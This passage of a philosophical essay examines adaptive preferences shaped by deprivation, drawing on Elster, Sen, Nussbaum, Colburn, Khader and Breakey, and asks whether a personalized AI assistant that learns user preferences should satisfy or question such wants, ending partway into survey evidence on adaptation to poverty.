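# Adaptive Preferences and Personalized AI: Whether to Satisfy or Correct Wants Shaped by Deprivation

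## What a purely personalized AI is, and the dilemma it faces

An adaptive preference is a preference that has shifted to fit what a person can get, or believes she can get. Philosophers and economists disagree about what else a preference needs to count as adaptive, but their usual examples come from poverty and the subordination of women, where people have gone without schooling, safety at home or money of their own for so long that they have stopped asking for them. Jon Elster and Amartya Sen brought the idea into philosophy and development economics in the 1980s as a reason to doubt that giving people what they prefer is the same as making their lives go well. It now matters for AI design too, because assistants increasingly learn what each user wants and try to provide it.

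Suppose a woman who carries bricks at a kiln asks an AI assistant on her phone how to make her wages last the month. She earns less than the men do for heavier loads. Her husband spends his pay on himself, and she feeds the children out of hers. She mentions this without complaint because it seems normal to her, and she wants a cheaper way to buy rice. The assistant can do as she asks each month and get better at helping her live on less than she is owed. Or it can conclude that she ought to want equal pay and a say over the household's money, and start steering her towards them, but then somebody else has decided what is good for her, and she might lose her job if she asks for equal pay.

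The woman is invented, but real cases are much like hers. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a brick-kiln worker who did not protest when the kiln paid women less for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma also saw nothing wrong in supporting the children alone while her husband kept his earnings. Nussbaum also talked with women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about these conditions and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. If an assistant had asked them before the programme what they wanted, they probably would not have mentioned water.

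A *purely personalized beneficent AI* tries to do each person good and takes that person's current wants as its only guide to what is good for her. Her current wants are what she now chooses, asks for or says she prefers, before anyone corrects them. This AI is an idealization, but a similar idea appears in AI research. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a thesis it calls preference matching, which holds that an AI is aligned with one person when it acts to maximize the satisfaction of that person's preferences. The paper rejects this thesis but finds that it and similar theses underlie most current practice.

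Even advocates of personalization don't propose a purely personalized AI. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for systems that adapt to each user within safety limits that apply to everyone. Those limits do little for the kiln worker, since no plausible safety rule forbids helping someone buy cheap rice. The paper's case for personalizing is strong, in part because it concerns people like the kiln worker. If 60% of the people who rate a model's answers prefer directness and 40% prefer caveats, a model trained on the average will be direct, and the 40% lose out. Because the raters are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, averaging tends to fail the people whose wants deprivation is most likely to have lowered. An assistant that learned from each of them individually would seem the obvious remedy.

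### How a system learns what someone wants

Developers usually train assistants on comparisons. A human rater picks one of two answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict such picks, and the developers tune the assistant to score well on the reward model. The standard form of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, treats all the raters as if they were one person. Personalization adds signals from the individual user. Some are implicit, such as how long she engages, how she edits a draft and where she takes the conversation. Others are explicit, such as ratings, corrections and stated preferences. Gârbacea describes several ways to use these signals. A system can turn a user's history into a numerical profile close to those of similar users, adjust a small number of the model's parameters for her, or store her past conversations and stated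 preferences and give them to the model with her next request. The last method requires no retraining.

Many of the training methods rest on a model of how wants produce choices. The commonest, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The probability that a person makes choice *c* grows exponentially with the expected utility *U* of that choice. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. She chooses at random when β is zero, and gets closer to always choosing the best option as β increases. To learn her preferences, the AI infers the utilities that would make her observed choices likely.

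Suppose the kiln worker has had ten chances to ask for the men's rate and has asked only once. The odds are nine to one in favor of keeping quiet, so the fitted gap in utility between keeping quiet and asking is the natural logarithm of nine, about 2.2, divided by β. The system infers that she prefers keeping quiet, and it may well be right. But the formula doesn't represent why the gap exists. A woman who never cared about the money, a woman who fears dismissal and a woman who gave up hoping years ago can all produce the same gap. A richer model could identify the fearful woman by including dismissal as a possible outcome, but it still couldn't distinguish the woman who never cared from the woman who gave up.

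More data of the same kind does not obviously help. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites a result by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that a large set of reward functions will fit any observed behaviour. Choosing among them requires assumptions about human rationality that the behaviour cannot confirm. Existing techniques also represent a person's preferences as one static reward function, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds the same assumption in personalized assistants, which take the preferences they currently infer as the target. That target leaves out anything the kiln worker stopped wanting before she picked up the phone.

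### Choices, statements, desires and values

The word "preference" covers several things that can differ within one person. *Revealed preferences*, a notion that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, are those a person's choices show, as when the kiln worker keeps quiet and buys the cheaper rice. *Stated preferences* are what she says she prefers when asked. *Desires* are the states of mind that, together with her beliefs, explain her choices, though she can also have desires she neither acts on nor mentions. Her *values* are her views about what is good, fair or worth wanting, and they may conflict with her desires.

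Choices are the easiest of these to observe, but they are a poor guide to the rest. Nussbaum objects that revealed preference leaves no way to talk about wishes people never act on, and that an observer can't interpret an act without first assuming something about the person's aims. Gabriel adds that choices give reliable information only about situations people actually encounter. Nobody has offered the kiln worker the men's rate, so her choices don't show whether she would accept it.

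Asking her what she wants would sometimes be enough. What people say and what they do often diverge, and *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) takes one reason from behavioural economics, which is that people's surroundings constrain what they do. A question can bring out a desire that her choices hide. But adaptation, as Sen describes it, changes the desire too. Gabriel quotes Sen's remark that someone with a life of misfortune and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people who grew up in better circumstances. Gabriel warns that an AI that responds to preferences, even in combination with expressed intentions, could be acting on badly compromised data.

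Values look more promising, since a woman might stop wanting equal pay for herself and still think it unfair that her daughter gets less. But Jayamma seems not to have had even such a value to draw on, since by Nussbaum's account she had no sense that she was being wronged.

Many philosophers turn at this point to *idealized preferences*, meaning what a person would want with full information and sound reasoning. A purely personalized AI, as defined here, does not use them because they are not what the person currently wants. It is harder to say whether they are still her own in some sense that matters, and much of the dilemma depends on the answer.

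### What it is for her life to go well

Whether the assistant fails the kiln worker by finding her the rice depends on what well-being is. Derek Parfit divided the answers into three families, a division the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats as standard. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person for reasons beyond her enjoying or wanting them.

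For a hedonist, the kiln worker's welfare depends on how she feels. If she has stopped minding the unequal wage, then on this view the inequality itself does not harm her, though the missing money may. Nussbaum opens her chapter with a passage from Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife explains to her husband that women with low self-regard do not feel neglect as unjust, so it does not hurt them.

The simplest version of the desire theory holds that a person is better off to the extent that her present desires are fulfilled. A purely personalized AI in effect applies this theory, which most philosophers think fails. The encyclopedia's first counterexample is an angry adolescent whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He is holding a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger. Another case is closer to deprivation. An orphan began training as a monk at the earliest age and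 has led a very sheltered life. He can now stay, or leave to become a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of either alternative. Nobody has threatened him and his want may be sincere, but it still seems possible that his life would be better if he left.

On an objective list theory, the kiln worker is badly off whatever she feels or wants. The common complaint is that such theories are élitist, because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some defenders accept the charge and reply that a theory can be élitist and true. Others adopt a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit someone only if she also enjoys or desires them. A theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, which is easy to forget when discussing "correcting" preferences. Someone can believe that equal pay would be good for the kiln worker whether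 or not she wants it, and also believe that nobody may push her towards it. Judging that her wants are a poor guide to her good is different from paternalism, which means overriding or steering her choice for her own good without her consent.

Sen responded to lowered expectations by changing what gets measured. He called something a person does or is, such as being able to read or being well nourished, a *functioning*, and the real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person uses it, a *capability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Capability Approach* (2011) illustrates the difference with voting. A woman may have the legal right to vote but lack the capability because the polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport, or because she risks violence if she turns up. A woman who could easily vote but stays at home has the capability without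 the functioning.

Sen preferred this measure to satisfaction because, if help goes wherever it produces the most satisfaction, how much a person gets depends on how easy she is to please. People who cope with deprivation by expecting little can be pleased with little, but their capability does not shrink with their expectations. An assistant using this measure could notice that the kiln worker has no real chance of earning the men's rate without deciding that she should pursue it. It would still need a reason to single out that freedom from the countless others she lacks.

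### The argument in five steps

The dilemma can now take a more exact form.

1. A purely personalized AI's only guide to a person's good is her own wants.
2. Deprivation has lowered some people's wants.
3. Acting on lowered wants as they stand helps keep the deprivation in place.
4. Departing from those wants needs a standard of what is good for the person that her wants do not supply.
5. So for these people the AI either entrenches deprivation or stops being purely personalized.

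Step 1 is a definition, so nobody can refute it, although a designer can decline to build the AI it defines. Steps 2 to 4 are claims that can be disputed, and they are of quite different kinds.

The claim that deprivation has lowered people's wants is empirical, and a few vivid life stories do not establish it, because someone who never complains may want a great deal and see no use in mentioning it. Nussbaum writes that Jayamma did not waste time yearning for what could not change, which might mean that she lacked the desire or that she had learned to set it aside.

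The claim in step 3 is causal and easy to overstate. *Entrenchment* means making an adaptive preference, or the deprivation behind it, last longer than it otherwise would. Finding cheaper rice for the kiln worker does not clearly do that, because the little money she saves may let her risk an argument with the foreman next year.

Step 4 is the philosophical step, and its weak point is the phrase "her wants". If the phrase covers only her current wants, the step is nearly trivial, because any departure from them must by definition be guided by something else. That something else could be her own values, her second thoughts, or what she would want if she knew what the women at the next kiln earn. An AI that followed these would no longer be purely personalized in the strict sense, but it is hard to see why anyone should object. The dilemma has force only if the correction has to come from an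 *outside standard*, a view of what is good for a person that is not derived from her wants in any form.

### The same choice in public policy

Nussbaum faced a version of this problem when she asked which preferences can ground basic political principles, the kind that go into constitutions. She placed her answer between two extremes. *Subjective welfarism* holds that all the preferences people now have count equally in politics, and that a society should choose by adding them up in some way. *Platonism*, a label she uses while doubting that it fits Plato, holds that whether people want something is basically irrelevant to whether it is good, so an independent argument about value can justify even radical departures from what they want.

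Nussbaum finds decent motives behind both welfarism and platonism. Welfarists want to respect people and not impose outside goals on them, while platonists care about justice and have noticed how often power and greed shape what people settle for. But a welfarist has to conclude that an unjust wage structure should stay as it is because Jayamma accepted it, and that the women in Andhra Pradesh did not need clean water because they did not agitate for it. A platonist gives too little weight to the fact that those women were glad of the changes and would not choose to go back. Few people hold either view in its pure form. Nussbaum names Milton Friedman and Robert Bork as genuine subjective welfarists, and thinks that probably no modern theorist of social welfare is a complete platonist.

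Recent writing on AI has moved towards the same two poles. Gârbacea is closer to the welfarist pole, though her safety limits moderate her position. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a workshop position paper, leans the other way and argues that human preferences, even at their most coherent, frequently drive societies towards dysfunction.

The problem is somewhat different for an assistant than for a constitution. An assistant with one user has no preferences to aggregate across people, so it inherits from welfarism only the refusal to rank a person's wants against one another. Legislators can guarantee a right and leave the woman to decide whether to use it, but the assistant has to answer her question about rice tonight, and what it says or leaves out reflects some view of what would help her. It can also ask her questions, which legislators can hardly do with every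 citizen.

Nussbaum's own position starts from an independent account of the most important capabilities. It makes capability the political goal and leaves functioning to choice, so a woman may decline what the state secures for her. People's desires help shape the list of capabilities and give it limited support. This position is much gentler than platonism, but under the five-step argument it has already given up pure personalization, because the women's gladness about the water only supports a standard that Nussbaum had argued for on other grounds.

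## What makes a preference adaptive

When deprivation lowers someone's wants, she may lose a want she once had, never form it, or keep it but give up hope. She may also keep it and say nothing, which looks the same to an observer. Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences have concentrated on different cases among these, and they disagree about what is wrong in them.

Four cases help to compare them. The first two are already familiar. They are Jayamma, who accepted unequal pay and a husband who kept his earnings, and the malnourished women near Mahabubnagar in Andhra Pradesh. The third is Vasanti, another woman Nussbaum writes about, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, something that came with leaving her own family and depending on a man. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women go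 to the police. The fourth case is an invented one, in which a keen hill runner loses the use of his legs in an accident, joins a choir, and after a few years says he prefers singing to running.

### The fox and the grapes

Elster set out his account in "Sour grapes", an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. A utilitarian, who judges social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants, has to conclude that the fox loses nothing by going without. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster asks why want satisfaction should decide who gets what when people's prospects have shaped their wants.

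Elster describes adaptive preferences as a way of relieving tension. Wanting many things one can't have is hard to live with, and people can ease the strain through what the psychologist Leon Festinger called the reduction of cognitive dissonance. They don't choose or notice this, because it happens "behind my back", as Elster puts it, through something more like a drive than a desire. It also tends to overshoot, so people end up wanting less than they could get.

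Elster excludes other processes that can bring wants into line with possibilities. One is learning. A farm labourer who moves to the city may come to prefer it because he has found out what it offers, or because he has got used to it. If he has learned something, moving back to the farm usually won't undo the change, whereas an adaptive preference would reverse when he returned. Another is precommitment, as when a couple marry partly to stop themselves leaving each other on a whim. They limit their options because of what they prefer, whereas in adaptation limited options shape the preference. Elster also excludes manipulation, where somebody else deliberately shapes the person's wants.

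Elster faults adaptive preferences for a lack of autonomy, which he separates from any loss of happiness. His main example is the Industrial Revolution. Suppose a villager rates village life at 10, factory life at 8 and life in a richer industrial society at 7. Then industry arrives and changes what he wants, and he rates the same three lives at 3, 6 and 9. (The numbers are made up, but they have the pattern Elster specifies.) Now living the factory life, he has dropped from 10 to 6, yet he would hate to go back. A utilitarian who only ranks preferences can't say whether the change was good, because the villager's preference between village and factory has reversed. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to call it a mistake. Elster rejects that conclusion because the villager's new wants are more his own, and he doesn't believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest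 gain in autonomy.

Similarly, the government programme near Mahabubnagar left the women more discontented but unwilling to go back. An assistant that judged the programme by the women's satisfaction would have counted it a failure.

Elster admits that he can't define an autonomous want, but he does offer two tests. If someone wants to do a thing, is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows all this, then necessity can't have shaped the want. The other test, which he puts forward tentatively, compares a person's preferences before and after her options change. Write *x P₁ y* when she strictly prefers *x* to *y* under the old options, and *x P₂ y* when she does so under the new ones. Her preferences pass if there is no pair of options for which

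$$x\,P_1\,y \quad\text{and}\quad y\,P_2\,x$$

Under this test, a preference may fade into indifference or develop out of it, but it may not reverse. A fox who used to want grapes passes if he stops caring about them, but fails if he now prefers to go without them.

The runner fails the test too, since he used to prefer running to singing and now prefers singing. That seems harsh, given how well he has coped. Elster could reply that the runner learned something in the choir, in which case he would still prefer singing if his legs recovered. But they won't recover, so nobody can find out whether he would.

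Nussbaum thinks Elster condemns too many changes in preference. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and are probably better off for it. Nussbaum herself gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world, and short adults give up on professional basketball. All of them did roughly what the fox did, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. They differ from people whom feudalism kept from aspiring to political equality, but on her view the only way to explain the difference is to say that people have a right to equality and not to operatic fame, and Elster has no theory of what people have a right to.

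Elster's exclusion of manipulation is also a problem. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* that men wanted women's sentiments as well as their obedience, and used the whole force of education to get them. Elster doubts that rulers can deliberately shape wants this way. He thinks subjects adapt because frustration is unbearable, and that rulers merely benefit. If Mill is right about women's upbringing, then much of what other writers call adaptive preference is manipulation in Elster's terms. Elster would also condemn those wants as non-autonomous, but his account of adaptation wouldn't cover them.

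### Influences that have to stay hidden

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptation is bad because it undermines autonomy, but thinks Elster has not explained why. In the book that followed the essay, Elster treats autonomy as whatever remains after removing the desires that suspect mechanisms produced, so he can't appeal to autonomy to explain why those mechanisms are suspect.

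Elster must also distinguish adaptation from *character planning*, in which a person deliberately reshapes her wants to fit options she knows are limited. The Stoics and Buddhists recommended this, and Elster doesn't object to it. He thinks a planner usually learns to value what she can have, while the fox belittles what he can't have. But both processes start from the same limits and can end in the same want.

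Colburn considers several ways to distinguish adaptive preferences from character planning. Causation doesn't separate them, because planning has causes too. The mere fact that adaptation is unconscious isn't enough either, since people get hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and this doesn't threaten their autonomy. A third idea is that in character planning, a person's wants about what to want govern their other wants. Against this, Colburn uses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a wife does not want to wash the dishes and also wishes she had no such disobedient wants. Her wish about her wants is the more suspect one, because her upbringing put it there.

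Colburn's own proposal defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values if she reflects on them, and her reflection must be independent. *Covert influence* removes that independence. An influence on a want is covert when the person must be unaware of it for it to explain the want. Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film and the audience come out wanting some. A viewer who discovers the trick may still want ice cream, but either for some other reason or as a craving that feels alien to her. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realizes that his only ground for the belief is that they are out of reach. Character planning, by contrast, is conscious, so it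 is never covert.

This distinction is clearer than any of Elster's, but it classifies some troubling cases as harmless. Jayamma knew that the pay at the kiln would not change. If she could have said that she didn't mind because minding was pointless, her acceptance was not covert. Colburn has a possible answer. Tagore's wife explains her own past acceptance in almost exactly this way, but she does so in retrospect, and perhaps she could not have done so at the time.

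Colburn takes up a harder case for his account from David Zimmerman, who worries about people with drastically reduced options who consciously set out to get rid of the desires that make them unhappy. A woman who trained herself out of wanting an education, and approved of having done so, would seem to count as autonomous on Colburn's account. Many people would find her case at least as worrying as the fox's.

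### Contentment and central goods

Sen is less interested in how a want came about. He objects to using satisfaction as a measure of well-being, and his objection would hold even if nothing were wrong with how a person became content. Nussbaum quotes him as writing that "quiet acceptance of deprivation and bad fate affects the scale of dissatisfaction generated", and that utilitarians then treat the distorted scale as authoritative. On his view, failing to get enough food matters in itself, whether or not the hungry person minds.

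His typical case is a woman who doesn't desire some basic good because she has never had it, or because people have told her it is not for people like her. This is broader than the fable, because she may never have wanted the good at all. In their introduction to the volume that contains Elster's essay, Sen and Williams note that a person under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience to think of it.

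In Nussbaum's account, habit, fear, low expectations and unjust background conditions distort people's choices and even their wishes for their own lives. As a result, they undervalue central human capabilities that they may later come to value. She thinks undoing this can take two stages, in which the person first sees that her situation is bad and then sees herself as a citizen with a right to something better. Vasanti already knew her situation was bad, so Nussbaum calls her adaptation the shallowest. Jayamma and the women near Mahabubnagar had to go through both stages. In all these cases, the fault lies in what the person fails to value, so anyone who uses the account must already have a list of what is worth valuing.

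Serene Khader's definition, from *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), makes that dependence explicit. In her account a preference is adaptive when it meets three conditions:

1. It conflicts with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing.
3. She would be likely to change it if she examined it critically.

Each condition excludes cases that the other accounts struggle with. The runner's love of singing is excluded because it does him no harm, and the same goes for everyone who gave up on basketball. A wealthy man who ruins his health on expensive wine is excluded because nothing in his circumstances pushed him into it. A nun who fasts severely, and would continue after any amount of honest reflection, is excluded by the last condition even if she grew up poor. But that condition requires someone to forecast whether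 a person would change her mind before she has done so. Khader wants the person herself to take part in the judgement, which makes a mistaken forecast less dangerous but no easier to avoid.

### The same four cases under each account

Applied to the four cases, the definitions give quite different results.

| | Elster | Colburn | Sen | Nussbaum | Khader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vasanti** | No, she still wanted the violence to stop | Probably not, if she knew why she stayed | Only partly, since her unhappiness would show | Yes, but shallow | Yes, if putting up with abuse is a preference |
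| **Jayamma** | Yes, if hopelessness removed the want or stopped it forming | Only if the reason she didn't mind had to stay hidden | Yes | Yes, and deep | Yes, if unequal pay damages her basic flourishing |
| **Women near Mahabubnagar** | Probably not, since they learned something | Probably not, since ignorance need not be covert | Yes | Yes, and deep | Yes |
| **The runner** | Perhaps, since his preference flipped | No, if he knows why he took up singing | His contentment may hide a loss | No, unless he stops wanting something central | No |

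Surprisingly, the women near Mahabubnagar, who are the most severely deprived people in the table, may not have had adaptive preferences at all on Elster's account, which began the debate. They changed what they wanted after the programme gave them new information, and the change lasted. Elster would call that learning, and he thinks a utilitarian can deal with it by giving more weight to the preferences of people who know both sides. If that is right, an assistant could start helping these women by telling them about clean water and diet, without any theory of flourishing. But the women also came to see themselves as people with a claim on the local government, and that change is harder to describe as gaining information.

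Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, denies that Vasanti's preferences had adapted, since she hated the abuse throughout. He thinks she came to believe that her hatred of it didn't matter, and he calls this resignation. Resignation can come from learned helplessness, when someone finds that nothing she does makes any difference, or from learned worthlessness, when others teach her that her happiness is unimportant. Nussbaum seems partly aware of this problem, since she wonders in passing whether "preference" is the right word for Vasanti's willingness to put up with abuse.

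If Breakey is right, even a purely personalized AI might not have failed Vasanti. She wanted the violence to end and wanted more control over her economic position, and she might well have said so if asked. An assistant would fail her if it considered only that she stayed. For people in her position, the problem is which of their current wants the AI acts on, and it can choose better among them without any outside standard.

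The runner's case shows how easily someone could misuse Sen's argument. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon notes growing evidence that disabled people report welfare no worse than other people's, and sometimes better. A careless reader of Sen might attribute these reports to adaptation and discount them. But that assumes life with a disability goes worse, which the reports give some reason to doubt. The runner could also be right about singing but have lowered his expectations elsewhere. If he no longer minds that half the buildings in his town have steps and no ramp, Nussbaum would have grounds to worry.

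### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

Adaptation is easily confused with other things, including fearful silence and getting used to pain. Nussbaum points out that oppressed women often say one thing in public and another to people they trust, and sometimes only their covert actions reveal what they want. Their preferences have not changed. Similarly, a kiln worker's back may bother her less after ten years, but she would still take a lighter load if the foreman offered it. Breakey sets this kind of change aside because it affects how satisfied a person feels without altering her preferences. It does matter to Sen, because it distorts a measure of satisfaction as much as adaptation does.

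False belief is the phenomenon most easily confused with adaptation. Elster imagines a man who doesn't get a promotion. The man might tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which misreads the situation, or decide that the job wasn't worth having, which changes his evaluation of it. Only the second response is adaptive in Elster's sense. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes is a borderline case, because in the French version he thinks the grapes are too green, which is a false belief about the grapes.

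Because of confusions like these, Laura Engel (2017), in *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice*, wants to drop the word "preferences" and speak separately of adaptive beliefs, choices, desires and values, though she supports Khader's general approach. She worries that development workers might otherwise intervene wrongly or underestimate what the person would lose from an intervention. The distinction is at least as useful for an AI assistant that gives advice, because each of the four calls for a different response.

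When a person's beliefs have adapted to deprivation, the adviser can offer evidence. A woman who thinks her children's constant stomach trouble is normal may need only the facts, in a form she has reason to trust.

An adaptive choice is different from an adaptive preference. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* opens with a mother who marries off her ten-year-old daughter. The mother knows that child marriage is harmful and doesn't think it good, but she can't feed the girl, and a husband with money can. Explaining the harms to her again would be useless and rather insulting. She needs food or some other way to keep her daughter alive. An adviser who can offer neither should at least avoid treating her choice as evidence of what she wants.

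Adaptive desires are harder to change. A woman may know that other women train as health workers, and even have a place open to her, and still not want to take it. Facts and options won't necessarily make her want it, but examples sometimes do. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos with the women's organization SEWA. Datania said that when poor women saw other poor women working in health on the videos, they began to think that they could learn to do it too. An assistant might similarly tell the user about someone in her position who did something unexpected, without pressing the point.

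Engel is most cautious about values, because a person's sense of who she is depends on them. If an adviser tries to change them, she may end up in conflict with herself, distressed and less able to act. Some values are also sacred, in the psychologists' sense that a community treats them as infinitely important and forbids comparing them with anything else. Even deliberating about such a value violates it, so a gentle conversation can do harm. An assistant that invites a devout user to weigh the pros and cons of a religious duty may offend her just by asking, whatever she decides.

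### Is adaptation a fault at all?

Elster opened the chapter on adaptive preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* with La Fontaine's version of the fable of the fox and the grapes. La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox did better to dismiss the grapes than to complain. Several philosophers think that, at least in many cases, adapting as the fox did is better than complaining.

Breakey sets out Donald Bruckner's argument that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. On this view, the preference's origin does not determine whether it is rational. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her through relentless tennis practice in the hope of making money from her. Now an adult and free of them, she loves tennis. Someone who stopped her from playing on the ground that her love of the game was not autonomous would harm her a second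 time.

The runner easily passes Bruckner's test. Unfortunately, the wife in Friedman's example also passes, because she would examine her wish to be obedient and find it admirable. Bruckner could require better reflection, but he would then have to say how much better. If the wife may reflect using whatever beliefs her upbringing gave her, the test accepts too many preferences. If she must first have full information about all the lives she might have led, hardly anyone's preferences will pass, and those of comfortable people will do little better than hers.

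Breakey himself defends one kind of change, which he names *Hellenistic adaptation* after the Stoics and Epicureans. A person finds that wanting something is not making her happy, because she has little chance of getting it or because pursuing it takes too much sacrifice, and she stops wanting it. She may do this deliberately or almost without noticing. In its favour, he argues that an unattainable want causes anxiety while it lasts and disappointment when it goes unmet. It can also be painful simply to have, like an itch, and it competes with wants that she could satisfy. It gives power to others too, since, as the Stoic Epictetus argued, whoever can grant or withhold what a person wants is her master.

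The fox's response is worse, on this view, because he falsely concludes that nobody should want the grapes, when he could have concluded only that he would do better not to want them. Breakey applies the same distinction to a woman who lives under illiberal conditions and decides that she prefers not to have a working life. Her decision may be rational, but she makes the fox's mistake if she goes on to believe that a working life would be wrong for her daughters, whatever opportunities they turn out to have. Her adapted preferences should therefore govern what she consents to for herself, but they are poor evidence about which opportunities other people should have.

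This is a good reply to Elster and a reason not to treat adapted people as defective. It is less effective against Sen and Nussbaum. Breakey allows that adaptation can go wrong when it rests on mistakes. He cites Epictetus's remark that men flatter girls of fourteen as "mistresses", and the girls come to place all their hopes in looking attractive. They have adapted to what they think is their best chance of happiness, without knowing about the others. The women near Mahabubnagar were in much the same position. The defence therefore covers only adaptation based on accurate information about one's options, which people without schooling or contact with other ways of living are the least likely to have.

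Breakey also takes the person's circumstances as fixed. Given that the kiln will never pay her more, Jayamma may well be wise not to fret about it. But adapting can be sensible even when it is bad that a person had to adapt. It doesn't follow that the kiln should never pay her more, or that an adviser who could help change its practice should treat her calm as a reason not to.

Dale Dorsey goes further and calls adaptive preferences a red herring. Varying the cases shows the appeal of this view. If the runner and Jayamma had adapted by exactly the same psychological process, most people would still be troubled by her wage but not by his singing. And if Jayamma had come to accept her wage through years of careful Stoic exercises, she would still be getting less than the men for heavier work. In both comparisons, the object of the want matters far more than the fact of adaptation. On this view,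 adaptation explains why a deprived person doesn't complain, but it can't show that she is deprived.

Elster and Colburn would object that the process matters because autonomy matters. That is a fair reply, but it concedes that adaptation is objectionable only by the standard of autonomy. Everyone in the debate likewise depends on some standard to judge adaptation. If a person's well-being consists only in getting what she now wants, then an assistant that finds the kiln worker cheaper rice has served her well, however she came to want so little. Anyone who thinks the assistant has failed her must be using a different standard.

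One view is that a preference is adaptive if it was not formed autonomously. This avoids prescribing what people should want, but it doesn't count a preference as adaptive if the person knowingly gave something up. It also won't persuade people who don't value autonomy, as Colburn accepts of his own argument. Bruckner instead tests whether a person would endorse her want on reflection. This stays closer to what she herself thinks, but for that reason, wants she has learned to approve of tend to pass.

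A more promising idea is to rely on the person's own judgement once she has tried the alternative. The women near Mahabubnagar were glad of the changes, which seems to be strong evidence that the changes were good for them. But if the tastes of Elster's labourer simply follow his surroundings, he will prefer wherever he lives, city or farm, so his gladness after moving is no evidence that the move was good. A judgement made in hindsight is evidence only if the person has learned something and has not just adapted again, and an adviser has to act before it is available.

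The remaining candidates, including Nussbaum's list of capabilities, depend on a view of what is good for people. Hybrid theories of well-being seem gentler because they also require the person to want or enjoy the good, but Sen and Williams noticed a problem with making desire a condition. Equal pay could matter a great deal to a kiln worker's well-being while she wanted it only faintly, but not at all once she stopped wanting it. Khader's definition avoids this problem because a woman can meet it without wanting the good at all, provided she would want it again on reflection. To apply the definition, though, an adviser needs a view of basic flourishing and a guess about how she would change her mind.

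## Whether deprived people really want less

Philosophers have mostly relied on life stories such as Jayamma's to show that deprivation lowers people's wants. Economists and survey researchers have studied much larger groups, but most measured health, satisfaction or aspirations rather than wants. Inferring what people want from those measures takes some care.

### Sen's two health surveys

Sen's best-known numbers come from a health survey of Singur, a rural area near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. The survey is probably *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, which Lal and Seal published in 1949. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health. Only 2.5% of the widows did, and no widow called her health indifferent. Widows were among the most deprived people in rural Bengal, and Sen thought they reported less illness because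 they had come to accept poor health as normal.

Sen's other case compares two Indian states. When he wrote about them, people in Kerala lived to about 74 on average, longer than people elsewhere in India, but reported the most illness. People in Bihar lived much shorter lives and reported very little illness. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, wealthier Indians also tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although mortality is higher among the poor. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used a national survey from 1995–96 that recorded objective signs of disability and ill health alongside people's ratings of their own health. They found that an older woman's region generally had a significant effect on how she perceived her health.

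But all of these are reports of health, and a widow who says she is well might still want a doctor's visit. She might also not know that she is ill. In *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, Onur and Velamuri (2018) compared people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a person can fail to report it without having resigned herself to it. Kerala also has better schools and clinics than Bihar, and people who see doctors learn about more of their illnesses.

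The surveys are weak evidence that deprived people want less, but they support Sen's objection to judging how people are doing by how much they complain. An assistant that gave the most help to whoever complained most would have favoured the widowers in Singur.

### Whether people get used to being poor

If people adapt to poverty, their satisfaction should fall when they become poor and then recover while they are still poor. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, looked for this recovery in a German survey that asked the same people every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They used about 438,000 observations of 53,867 people between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median.

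The researchers then estimated a model of this form:

$$W_{it}=\alpha_i+\gamma_t+\beta C_{it}+\sum_k \theta_k D^k_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

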